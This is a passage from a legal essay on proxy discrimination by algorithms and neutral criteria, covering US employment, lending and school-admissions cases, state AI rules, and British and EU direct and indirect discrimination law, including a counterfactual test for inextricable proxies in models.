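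In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because his complaint did not allege facts from which she could infer that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She allowed his disparate impact claims to go ahead and held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed over to it part of the job of rejecting applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had filed a brief supporting Mobley on whether the law covers a company like Workday.

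Mobley's education illustrates what a proxy claim might have required. He graduated from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so anyone who sees the college's name on a résumé can guess the applicant's race and sex with few errors. Like Fagan's high school, the proxy works in only one direction, because most Black men did not attend Morehouse. To prove intent, Mobley would have to show that Workday's software marked down Morehouse graduates, and that someone responsible for the software knew this and kept it that way because of race. An applicant who has received only rejection emails can plead few of these facts.

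The surviving impact claims may help him find out, because they entitle him to seek documents about how the software scores people. Those documents could reveal a proxy, a warning or a rejected alternative. If the law allowed only claims of intentional discrimination, his case might have ended in 2024, before he could request those documents. Car-loan applicants will face the same difficulty if the courts accept the CFPB's reading of the credit statute.

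In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join his age claim, which is also a claim of disparate impact. She did not decide whether the software had disadvantaged older people. Workday then argued that California's civil rights law did not apply, although the company has its headquarters there. At a hearing in June 2026 the judge called this argument "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, and said it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. Later reports that month, including Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), said that Workday would have to face the claims, though this ruling, too, decided only that the case could continue.

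In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on a disparate-impact theory, which left the workers to sue on their own. It has also moved to withdraw the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' best-known provision, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

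If the earlier models selected job applicants instead of borrowers, the model with X would accept 60 percent of group B and 88.6 percent of everyone else. That ratio is 68 percent, so the model would fail the four-fifths test. The model with W would accept 72 and 83.4 percent, a ratio of 86 percent, and would pass.

Another provision is closer to Fagan's argument. Under the guidelines, an employer should use the selection procedure with less adverse impact when two procedures serve its purpose and are about equally valid. An employer that knew of both models and chose X would be going against written federal guidance, which a worker could cite as one sign that the stated reason was a pretext. Withdrawing the guidelines would take away the worker's argument but would not affect an employer's liability under Title VII itself for refusing a suitable alternative.

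### State rules that name proxies

Since January 2026, an Illinois statute has barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes when they use artificial intelligence in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The same law forbids them to use AI that has the *effect* of discriminating. Under the zip code ban, workers don't have to argue about how closely a zip code must match a protected class, but an employer could still argue about what it means to use one "as a proxy". If a warehouse gives priority to people who live nearby because they arrive on time, it uses zip codes for a reason unrelated to race, even if the neighborhood is nearly all white.

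California's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, define a proxy more broadly, as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected trait. The definition does not require intent, but it does not make every proxy unlawful. An employer breaks the rules if it uses an automated system or selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates, and it can raise the usual defenses. A worker can therefore argue disparate impact without showing that anyone chose the proxy for its effect. To prove intentional discrimination, the worker would need more evidence than a close correlation, much as under federal law.

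In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule that covers both automated tools and human decisions in employment, housing and lending. A New Jersey lender whose model contains an unnecessary proxy for race can therefore be liable under state law even if it never knew about the proxy, although it may have a complete defense under the new Regulation B. Mortgage bankers sued over the rule in 2026. Their suit, like those against the CFPB, challenges a regulation and does not accuse anyone of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

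State rules can also change how courts treat testing. In California, whether an employer tested its system for bias is relevant to both a worker's claim and the employer's defense, as are the test's quality, how recent it was, its results and the employer's response. An employer that never tested may have to explain why. One that found a close proxy and replaced it can cite the test in its defense, but if it kept the proxy despite having an equally good model without it, the worker can use that as evidence of both intentional discrimination and disparate impact.

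## Neutral criteria chosen to change racial make-up

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended the use of race as a factor in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Quoting an 1867 Supreme Court decision, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." This principle suggests that if a college cannot use a proxy for race to admit fewer Black applicants, it cannot use one to admit more either. Fagan's argument could then be used against a school, employer or lender that picks a neutral criterion in order to accept more minority applicants.

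Roberts was writing about application essays, and said a college may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as it credits them for qualities such as courage or determination and not for their race. He warned colleges not to use essays or other means to bring back the system the Court had just struck down, but he did not say whether preferring applicants from certain neighborhoods would do that. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined him, repeated Justice Scalia's earlier statement that governments may undo the effects of past discrimination in ways that do not classify people by race. Scalia's example, in a 1989 case about construction contracts, was a preference for small or new businesses, which he accepted might help some racial groups more than others.

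In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi took a stricter view in a memorandum to recipients of federal money. She wrote that a neutral criterion is an unlawful proxy if they choose it because it correlates with a protected trait, or to help or hurt people with that trait. Her examples included recruiting in places picked mainly for their racial composition. She set no minimum for how closely a proxy must match the protected class, so a loose proxy counts if the purpose is racial. The memorandum is guidance and does not bind courts.

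### Fairfax County and Boston

The main court decisions on such criteria concern selective public schools. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Fairfax County, Virginia, used to choose students by an entrance exam, grades, essays and recommendations. In 2020–21 its students were 72 percent Asian American, 18 percent white, 3 percent Hispanic and just under 2 percent Black, according to the trial judge in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (Hilton, 2022).

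The Fairfax County School Board dropped the admissions exam for Thomas Jefferson High School in December 2020, after one member demanded that the board be explicit about how it would address the underrepresentation of Black and Hispanic students. According to Justice Alito's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2024), about 450 of the 550 places under the new policy go to the public middle schools, each of which gets a set number, and the other 100 are open to all applicants. SCOTUSblog reports that admissions officers do not know an applicant's name or race, but they consider whether the applicant comes from a low-income family, is learning English or attended a middle school that had sent few students there.

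Asian American applicants received between 65 and 75 percent of offers under the old policy. Under the new one they received 54 percent, although they were slightly less than half of the applicants, according to JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School*. Whether the policy had harmed them depended on what the new offers were compared with. Hilton compared them with offers from earlier years and ruled for the parents who had sued, finding that the board had wanted to change the school's racial make-up to the detriment of Asian Americans. In 2023 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit reversed his ruling. It compared each group's offers with its applications and found that Asian Americans had done better than any other group. It also held that the evidence could not prove a discriminatory purpose.

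In a passage quoted by the civil rights group Advancing Justice – AAJC, the majority pointed out that low-income Asian American students received far more offers than before. The policy had therefore hurt some Asian American applicants and helped others. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the Fourth Circuit had in essence allowed intentional discrimination "so long as it is not too severe".

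Boston's case had stronger evidence of motive. For 2021–22, the city's School Committee suspended the entrance exam for its three selective "exam schools" because of the pandemic. It gave a fifth of the places to the students with the best grades in the city and divided the rest among zip codes in proportion to their number of school-age children. White students' share of offers fell from 40 to 31 percent, and Asian American students' from 21 to 18 percent.

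At a public hearing on the plan, the committee's chair had mocked Asian names. The trial judge found that three of the seven members harbored racial animus and that the committee had chosen the criteria for their effect on racial demographics. The First Circuit nonetheless ruled against the parents, finding no violation because white and Asian American applicants still won places at a rate above their share of the applicant pool, as the Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence (2024) explained in its petition to the Supreme Court. The Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, again over a dissent by Alito and Thomas.

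A student's middle school in Fairfax or zip code in Boston does not come close to identifying the student's race, so Fagan's argument would fail at its first premise in both cases. Each criterion could also serve a purpose that does not depend on race, because spreading places across schools or zip codes gives able children from poor neighborhoods a better chance. The parents' claims therefore rested on direct evidence of what officials wanted, as did the successful challenge to North Carolina's voting restrictions.

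That makes the Boston result hard to defend. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, objects that proof of an unconstitutional motive normally shifts the burden to the government. Under the First Circuit's baseline, Boston did not have to show that it would have chosen the same criteria anyway. (Somin's wife was one of the lawyers for the Fairfax parents.)

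### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a third case, from Montgomery County, Maryland, which runs four selective "magnet" programs in its middle schools. In 2016 consultants reported significant racial disparities in the county's selective programs, and in 2017 the district introduced a new admissions process. The district screened every fifth grader and compared their test scores with those of children at schools with similar poverty rates, a method called local norming. It also considered whether a child had at least 20 academic peers at the local middle school, which could then offer them an advanced class.

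A parents' group, the Association for Education Fairness, sued in 2020. According to its lawyers, Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the Asian American share of invitations to the science program in Takoma Park fell from 45.6 percent in the three years before the change to 31.5 percent in the three years after.

The pandemic then made the district's in-person exam impractical, so the district switched to a lottery, which it still uses. To enter, a child must score at or above the 85th percentile on a standardized test, again compared with children at schools with similar poverty rates. Roper and colleagues write that, measured against the whole county, a child at one of the schools with the least poverty needed to reach the 93rd percentile in math, while a child at one of the poorest schools needed only the 60th. Asian American children disproportionately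 attend the schools with less poverty. In the lottery's first year, their share of admitted students fell at two of the magnet schools and rose at the other two, the district's lawyers, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026), write in *Brief in Opposition*.

The parents amended their complaint to challenge the lottery, and Judge Paula Xinis dismissed it in 2022 for two reasons. She found no disparate impact, because Asian Americans made up a larger share of admitted students than of applicants. She also thought the complaint did not plausibly allege a discriminatory purpose, because the lottery was a response to the pandemic and different officials had adopted it. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2026 on the first ground alone.

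In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the parents asked the Supreme Court whether they must show disparate impact before a court may consider evidence of intent. The Court replaced that with a narrower question about one way of measuring harm. It will decide whether challengers must show "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool" for the group they say the policy targeted. The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the district's on January 19, 2027. In late November the docket listed no argument date. A ruling is expected by the end of June, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*.

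Two other appeals courts have rejected the applicant-pool requirement. In New York, a change to a program for low-income students made some Asian American applicants ineligible for a fifth of the places at the city's specialized high schools, although the total number of Asian American students admitted rose in some years. The Second Circuit held in 2024 that a policy that excludes some people because of race can be unlawful even if it does not hurt their group overall. The Third Circuit agreed in a 2026 case from Philadelphia that a group-wide effect is only one possible kind of proof. Barley and colleagues reply that both courts still require some discriminatory effect and that the Maryland parents would lose in any circuit because they have no evidence of intent.

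### What the ruling could mean for algorithms

The applicant-pool test compares selection rates, because a group's share of the places exceeds its share of the applicants exactly when its selection rate is higher than the rate for all applicants. The test is therefore easy to apply to a model.

Suppose a state lending agency is choosing between the two equally accurate models from the earlier example, which each approve 800 of 1,000 applicants. One uses X, a near-perfect proxy for group B, and the other uses W, a much weaker proxy.

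| | Share of applicants | Share of approvals with X | Share of approvals with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 30 percent | 22.5 percent | 27 percent |
| Everyone else | 70 percent | 77.5 percent | 73 percent |

If the Supreme Court keeps the applicant-pool requirement, members of B could still sue an agency that chose X to exclude them, because their share of approvals is below 30 percent. But if the agency switched from X to W to approve more members of B, the other applicants would lose 36 approvals and still could not sue, because their share would remain above 70 percent. The requirement would protect most attempts to narrow a gap, because they usually leave the same group ahead.

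It would also protect some plainly hostile uses of a proxy. Suppose Asian Americans make up 100 of the agency's 1,000 applicants, and a model without the proxy would approve 92 of them. An official who wants fewer Asian American borrowers adds a proxy, and the number falls to 84. Asian Americans are still 10 percent of applicants and receive 10.5 percent of approvals, so their claim would fail even if they had an email in which the official admitted the aim.

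The Court could instead reject the requirement but insist on some other group-wide effect, such as worse results for the group than under an earlier policy. The baseline could then be the agency's previous model or an equally accurate alternative. The weaker proxy would serve both as a measure of the harm and as evidence of purpose. But when hundreds of models are equally accurate, a claimant could choose whichever baseline makes the harm look largest. Courts would have to decide whether to allow as baselines only models that the agency had used or considered.

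The rule most favorable to claimants would let individuals sue if the criterion denied them a fair chance, regardless of how it affected the rest of their group. An applicant could show this by having their file rerun through the model without the proxy. The rule would help a member of B whom the model with X refused. It would also help someone outside B who lost a loan when the agency switched to W, if they could prove a discriminatory purpose.

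None of these answers would make purpose easier to prove. In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), which Barley and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court considered the government's decision to end temporary protection from deportation for Haitians. Officials had made derogatory remarks about Haiti, but the Court thought the challengers were unlikely to prove that race was a motivating factor because the government had "a strong, race-neutral explanation". An agency whose proxy improves its predictions would surely make the same argument.

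The Montgomery County ruling will directly govern only claims under the Equal Protection Clause. It will probably also affect private institutions that take federal money, since the Court applied the constitutional test to Harvard through Title VI. Other statutes cover private lenders and employers that take no federal money, though courts might apply the ruling's reasoning to those statutes too.

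### Whether a racial goal is a discriminatory purpose

The Court's question leaves open whether a school's wish for a different racial mix is itself a discriminatory purpose. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian group that represents the Maryland parents and brought the Fairfax and Boston cases, thinks it is. In Culver (2025), *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny*, the foundation defines proxy discrimination as using a nonracial characteristic associated with race "to achieve a racial result". It wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to proxy discrimination, as they would to the use of race itself, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. Culver acknowledges that *Students for Fair Admissions* dealt only with direct racial preferences but thinks the decision's reasoning extends to proxies.

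Roper and colleagues, who are also the foundation's lawyers, add that the right to equal protection belongs to individuals. They argue that under the applicant-pool test, a school could set a racial target, reach it with a neutral criterion and then cite the resulting balance as its defense.

In *The Magnet School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* (2024), Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defends the use of race-neutral means to pursue racial goals. She argues that the Constitution bars governments from classifying people by race but not from having racial goals. For decades, justices who opposed racial preferences told governments to try race-neutral alternatives, advice that would make little sense if those alternatives were equally unlawful. She also warns that a ban on racial goals would endanger many other policies that officials adopt partly to narrow racial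 gaps.

Hellman separates two constitutional wrongs. If a rule classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny whatever the motive. If it does not, the wrong is intending to harm a group, and she does not think that wanting a more diverse school counts as that. The closeness of a proxy therefore matters more under her distinction than under the foundation's definition. A court that treated a near-perfect proxy as a racial classification, as the Ninth Circuit did in the Guam case, would not excuse a college for using it to help Black applicants. A loose proxy such as a zip code would be lawful unless the college meant to harm a group.

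Selective schools have a fixed number of places, which creates a difficulty for both Starr and Hellman. In an earlier ruling in the Maryland case, Xinis observed that a district that sets out to increase some groups' representation must "by necessity" decrease that of others. But in *Feeney*, the Supreme Court did not accept that an inevitable harm is an intended one. A school board could say that it wanted more Black students and acted only "in spite of" the loss to Asian American students.

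The foundation can persuasively reply that Massachusetts could describe its goal of rewarding veterans without mentioning sex, while a board that wants a different racial mix cannot describe its goal without mentioning race. The reply is less persuasive when a board wants to find talented children in poor neighborhoods and expects more of them to be Black. The foundation's definition also seems too broad, since it could cover a city that puts a vaccination clinic in a mainly Black neighborhood because death rates there are high.

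### Choosing the model with the smaller gap

Developers who look for a less discriminatory model face the same dispute, because they have to know how each version affects different races. Testing alone is easier to defend, because comparing a finished model's approval rates by race changes no one's score and so gives no applicant a reason to complain. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports Hellman's view that collecting racial information is not disparate treatment, though some ways of using it are. A court has also rejected the argument that the census classifies people unlawfully by asking their race.

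Choosing a model because of its racial results is harder to classify. Kim thinks it often isn't disparate treatment either, because developers always choose among many possible models. No "correct" model existed before anyone considered race, so no applicant was entitled to the version with the larger gap. She compares this choice to advertising a job more widely to attract a diverse pool. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a federal appeals court held that having to compete against a larger pool of qualified applicants does not legally harm white men.

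Bent (2020), *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, is more cautious. Its introduction imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field test. The written exam predicts success better for white candidates, and the field test predicts it better for everyone else. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test results by race, so the city would still break the law if it weighted the two parts differently for different races. An algorithm that weights its variables differently by race seems to do much the same thing. Bent nevertheless concludes that the law leaves some room for race-aware design, and he recommends looking for methods that are formally race neutral.

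Kim objects that Bent and others who defend race-aware algorithms as affirmative action wrongly assume that taking race into account is discrimination that needs a justification. That justification is hard to establish. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a factory's training program for Black workers, who held 1.83 percent of its skilled jobs but made up 39 percent of the local workforce. The Court relied partly on the fact that the plan was temporary and no white worker lost a job because of it. A lender that permanently builds a racial constraint into its model could not easily make the same case. *Students for Fair Admissions* has since made racial preferences even harder for public bodies to justify.

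Kim's approach avoids that problem if courts accept that choosing a fairer model is not discrimination. The Pacific Legal Foundation's argument conflicts with that premise, because a developer who picks W over X to help group B has used a neutral criterion to achieve a racial result.

The two also read precedent differently, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the most important case for developers. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost everyone who would have been promoted was white. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Some commentators read the ruling as limiting any change an employer makes for racial reasons. Kim thinks it protects people who had already studied for and taken the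 exam. The Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

Under Kim's reading, when the choice is made matters a great deal. A bank that compares X and W on past borrowers and then adopts W has designed a fairer process for future applicants. If the bank first scores this month's applicants with X, looks at who passed and then switches to W, it has done something closer to what New Haven did, although loan applicants do not study for a credit score. An employer that generates 60 equally accurate shortlists of known applicants and picks one with the most Black applicants is choosing among individuals by race, even if the model that produced the lists did not use race.

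The bank's reason for the switch also matters. If X predicts default only by revealing who belongs to B, a bank that drops X stops judging people by their group, and anyone who loses a loan as a result had benefited from that judgment. A bank that gives up $28,000 in profit to approve more members of B is easier to accuse of racial preference, and easier still if it trained its model to equalize approval rates. Each group's share of approvals would then match its share of applicants, which Roper and colleagues call racial balancing.

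## Exact proxies in British and European law

American courts usually ask why someone chose a neutral criterion, but British and European Union law puts less weight on the reason. The counterpart of disparate treatment is *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait. Even a well-meaning defendant can be liable for it. The counterpart of disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A defendant can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally has no such defense, but there are exceptions for age and, more narrowly, for jobs that genuinely require a particular trait.

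A claimant can win without showing what the defendant wanted or knew if the proxy is close enough. Courts have mostly required a very close match, but how close it looks depends on which people they compare.

### A swimming pool, a hotel and a cake

Eastleigh Borough Council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were the same age, but she swam free and he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council had directly discriminated by sex. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the council's motive was irrelevant, and the test was whether James would have received the same treatment "but for" his sex.

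Between the ages of 60 and 64, the rule matched sex exactly, since every woman swam free and every man paid. Outside that range it treated the sexes alike, so many of those who paid were women under 60. The match was exact only because the court compared men and women of the same age. It arose because the council had adopted pension ages that a statute explicitly set by sex.

In *Bull v Hall* (2013), also known as *Preddy v Bull*, the UK Supreme Court justices disagreed about which couples to compare. The Bulls, Christian hotel owners in Cornwall, gave double rooms only to "heterosexual married couples". In 2008 they turned away Martyn Hall and Steven Preddy, who were in a civil partnership because same-sex couples could not yet marry. All five justices ruled against the Bulls, but only three found direct discrimination. Lady Hale and Lord Toulson reasoned that every married couple could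 have a double room and no civil partners could, so the criterion was "indissociable" from sexual orientation. Lord Neuberger and Lord Hughes reasoned that the discrimination was indirect because the Bulls would also have turned away an unmarried heterosexual couple.

Both sides were right about whom the policy excluded, but they disagreed about whom to compare with Hall and Preddy. Under the regulations, marriage and civil partnership were not materially different. Lord Kerr, the third member of the majority, thought the discrimination would have been only indirect without this provision.

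The UK Supreme Court limited what counts as an exact proxy in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018). Gareth Lee, a gay man, ordered a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage" from a Belfast bakery, and the owners refused on religious grounds to make it. The trial judge thought supporting same-sex marriage was indissociable from sexual orientation. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous court, disagreed because people of every orientation support same-sex marriage. The bakery would have refused the same cake to a heterosexual customer and would have sold Lee a different one.

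Lee also claimed discrimination based on political opinion, which Northern Irish law forbids. Hale thought the message was much closer to his political opinion than to his sexual orientation, and that the message and the opinion were arguably indissociable. But she doubted this claim too, and resolved it by relying on the owners' right not to express a message they disagreed with.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) draws a test for direct discrimination by proxy from the British cases. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected trait, but not everyone with the trait has to be disadvantaged. A rule against pregnant workers meets this test even though most women are not pregnant at any given time, the reason the U.S. Supreme Court gave for the opposite result in *Geduldig*. It is not enough that nearly everyone disadvantaged has the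 trait. If the bank in the earlier example refused all 300 applicants with the variable X, 15 of them would be outside group B, so a British court that applied the test literally would call this indirect discrimination.

### From pregnancy to electricity meters

The EU's Court of Justice reached the same view of pregnancy in *Dekker* (1990). A Dutch training center refused to hire Elisabeth Dekker because she was pregnant and it would have had to pay for her leave. The Court held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be pregnant, and that the cost did not justify it.

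In *Maruko* (2008), a German pension fund refused a survivor's pension to a man whose male partner had died, because the couple had been in a registered partnership and not married. Same-sex couples could not marry in Germany, so no surviving same-sex partner could qualify. Unmarried heterosexual partners could not qualify either, but they had been free to marry. The Court held that the refusal was direct discrimination if German law put registered partners in a situation comparable to spouses', and left the question of comparability to the national court.

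The Court has sometimes accepted a less exact match between the proxy and the protected trait. According to Weerts and colleagues, it held in *WABE* (2021) that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs did not discriminate directly, since anyone may have a religion or belief. But it held that a ban on only *large* signs could discriminate directly, because some religions require a head covering. Someone wearing a large political badge would also break that rule, so not everyone it disadvantages has the protected trait.

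In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the match between the proxy and the protected group was even looser. A power company had put the electricity meters in one district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa on pylons, 6 to 7 m above the ground, compared with 1.7 m in other districts. People commonly called this the town's largest Roma district, though nobody had statistics on how many residents were Roma. Anelia Nikolova, who was not Roma, ran a grocery there. She could not read her meter and suspected that the company was overcharging her.

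The Court held that the law protected her anyway, because she suffered from a measure that she said the company had based on her neighbors' ethnicity. It also held that a mixed population did not rule out direct discrimination. What mattered was whether the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court listed evidence the Bulgarian judges could consider:

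- The company used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- According to Bulgaria's equality commission, it had said in other cases that Roma were mainly responsible for tampering and illegal connections.
- It called the tampering "common knowledge" and offered no proof of it, although the Bulgarian court had asked for some.
- It had treated everyone in the district as a suspect for nearly 25 years, whether or not anyone had touched their meter.

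If this evidence created a presumption of discrimination, the company would have to prove that its decision had nothing to do with ethnicity. The Court also said that judges must not let a company defeat the law by refusing to disclose information. This requirement could help someone challenging a secret model.

Closeness alone therefore did not establish direct discrimination in *CHEZ*. Weerts and colleagues distinguish *inherent* direct discrimination, where the criterion is inextricably linked to the trait, from *subjective* direct discrimination, where the trait influences someone's decision, consciously or not. The swimming pool case is the first kind. The meters fit the second better, because the district was only a rough stand-in for ethnicity and the Court looked at the company's reasons, which could include a stereotype held without hostility. Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova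 v CEZ Electricity* reports that the company agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian judges ruled, so no court made a final finding.

A ruling of December 18, 2025 concerned a numerical formula written into a statute rather than a trained model. Danish law requires plans to reduce the share of public family housing in certain disadvantaged areas if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up over half of the residents for five years. Some tenants lost their leases. All countries count as non-Western except the EU members, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few small or neighboring European states.

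According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a person's country of birth cannot by itself establish their ethnicity. But a criterion that covers many ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and documents from the drafting of the law can help to prove direct discrimination. The ruling leaves the Danish court to decide whether the law was based on the ethnic origin of most residents (reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025)). Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court, had gone further and found direct discrimination, but the judges did not fully adopt her opinion (EU Law Analysis (2026)). As in *CHEZ*, evidence of why a measure was adopted can make up for an inexact match between its criterion and ethnic origin.

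### Testing a model for an inextricable proxy

Lawyers have usually treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some of these algorithms discriminate directly. They argue that if a council is liable for using pension age, a company should be liable when its model uses an equally close proxy, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. They worked with the computer scientist Hilde Weerts on the 2024 framework, which turns Tschantz's distinction between capacity and use into two legal tests. The model must contain a criterion inextricably linked to a protected trait, and that criterion must have led the model to treat someone less favorably.

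Weerts and colleagues illustrate capacity with the same dataset on American adults' incomes in which Sharma found "husband" and "wife". Relationship to the householder is the feature most informative about sex, but its mutual information score is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they also count the men and women in each relationship category.

| Relationship to householder | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
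| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| All other categories | 13,863 | 12,932 |

Only about 14 percent of the women are listed as wives, but a proxy can meet this test even if it covers only part of a group.

The next check is whether the person would be in the category but for the protected trait. A wife would be a husband if she were a man, so "wife" passes. Weerts and colleagues contrast this with country of origin. Laos is an even better proxy than "wife" in the data, where all 23 people from Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. But 23 people are too few to rely on, and the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that country of birth does not establish ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts seem to want a *deterministic* link, in which the trait determines who meets the criterion, and not just a high correlation, though they acknowledge that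 no court has said so expressly.

The dataset contains no lending decisions, so the test of use needs a hypothetical model. Suppose a lender trains a model on similar data and requires a score of 600 for a loan. A woman listed as a wife scores 590. The tester changes "wife" to "husband", leaves the rest of her file alone and reruns the model. If she now scores 610, she was refused the loan because of the proxy. The proxy must have had a significant influence on the decision, but it doesn't have to be the main cause. If the model gives husbands and wives the same score, it contains a proxy for sex but doesn't use it against her.

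The lender then generally cannot justify the result, even if husbands do repay more often. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against insurance premiums based on sex, although sex helps predict claims.

A proxy that combines several variables is harder to test. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. The school's name and an early enough graduation year together reveal that a graduate is male, though the name alone doesn't. A model could learn that combination without anyone noticing. For a photograph, the test would require images of people who differ only in skin color. It is also unclear how many variables a court would let a claimant combine.

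### Objections and the cost of a looser test

The strict match makes sense because direct discrimination has almost no defense. Suppose a fire service requires recruits to carry a heavy hose up a ladder, and 95 percent of those who fail are women. If 95 percent were close enough, the test would be direct discrimination by sex, and the service would lose even if every firefighter had to do this at work. Treating the test as indirect discrimination lets a court ask whether the job requires it. For the same reason, most statistical proxies in a credit or hiring model, such as zip code, should be treated as indirect discrimination unless there is evidence like that in *CHEZ*.

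Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, would count discrimination as direct only when the discriminator regards a person's protected trait as a reason to treat them adversely. Eastleigh's council would then probably have discriminated only indirectly, because it did not count being male against anyone. A trained model would rarely discriminate directly unless someone had designed it with the trait in mind. This account fits ordinary ideas of blame better than *James* does, but adopting it would require the courts to abandon a rule they have applied for decades.

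The "but for" question can also classify too many cases as direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues describe a British case in which a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She would not have been in that relationship but for her sex, yet she lost because the tribunal found that she was dismissed because of the breakup, not her sex. Weerts and colleagues therefore offer their framework as a way to identify the clearest cases. A model that does not meet their tests can still discriminate directly in some other way.

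Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, doubt that any fixed statistical test can capture European law, which by design leaves judges to decide which groups to compare and how much disparity is too much. The hotel case supports them, since the judges agreed on the facts but disagreed about the comparison. A developer can still use the 2024 tests to find variables that a lawyer should review.

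### Knowledge and alternatives

A lender that uses an inextricable proxy discriminates directly even if it never noticed the link. Weerts and colleagues expect such unnoticed links to be common in machine learning, especially when they appear only in combinations of several variables. A claimant who relies on Fagan's argument in an American court would have to prove what the lender knew. In Europe, knowledge matters mainly when the match is inexact and the claimant has to show, as in *CHEZ*, that the trait influenced the decision.

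The availability of a weaker proxy matters a great deal to a claim of indirect discrimination, but not to one of direct discrimination, where the lender loses even if nothing else would predict repayment as well. In *CHEZ*, the equality commission said that other electricity companies had found different ways to stop tampering and had moved their meters back down. The Court held that if less restrictive methods would work, the high meters were not necessary and the company could not justify them. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) applies the same rule to software, arguing that an employer should use an equally accurate but less biased system if it can reasonably obtain one. She also warns that accuracy can mislead, because a model that correctly predicts whom biased managers will promote has only learned their bias.

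A court in Bologna, Italy, reasoned similarly in 2020 when it found indirect discrimination by the food delivery company Deliveroo. The company's algorithm lowered riders' rankings for missing shifts, even when they were on strike. According to *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of the algorithm, the company already exempted riders who had had an accident at work or could not use the app because of a fault. The court concluded that the algorithm ignored other reasons for absence because the company chose to design it that way, not because of a technical limit.

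If Fagan's college used a high school variable that it didn't need, it would probably lose in Europe however the court classified the claim. Using an exact proxy would be direct discrimination. Using an inexact one would be indirect discrimination that the college could not justify, because a less discriminatory variable would have worked as well. The classification matters more when the variable is useful and nothing else can replace it. The college would then still lose if the proxy were exact, but could try to justify using an inexact one.
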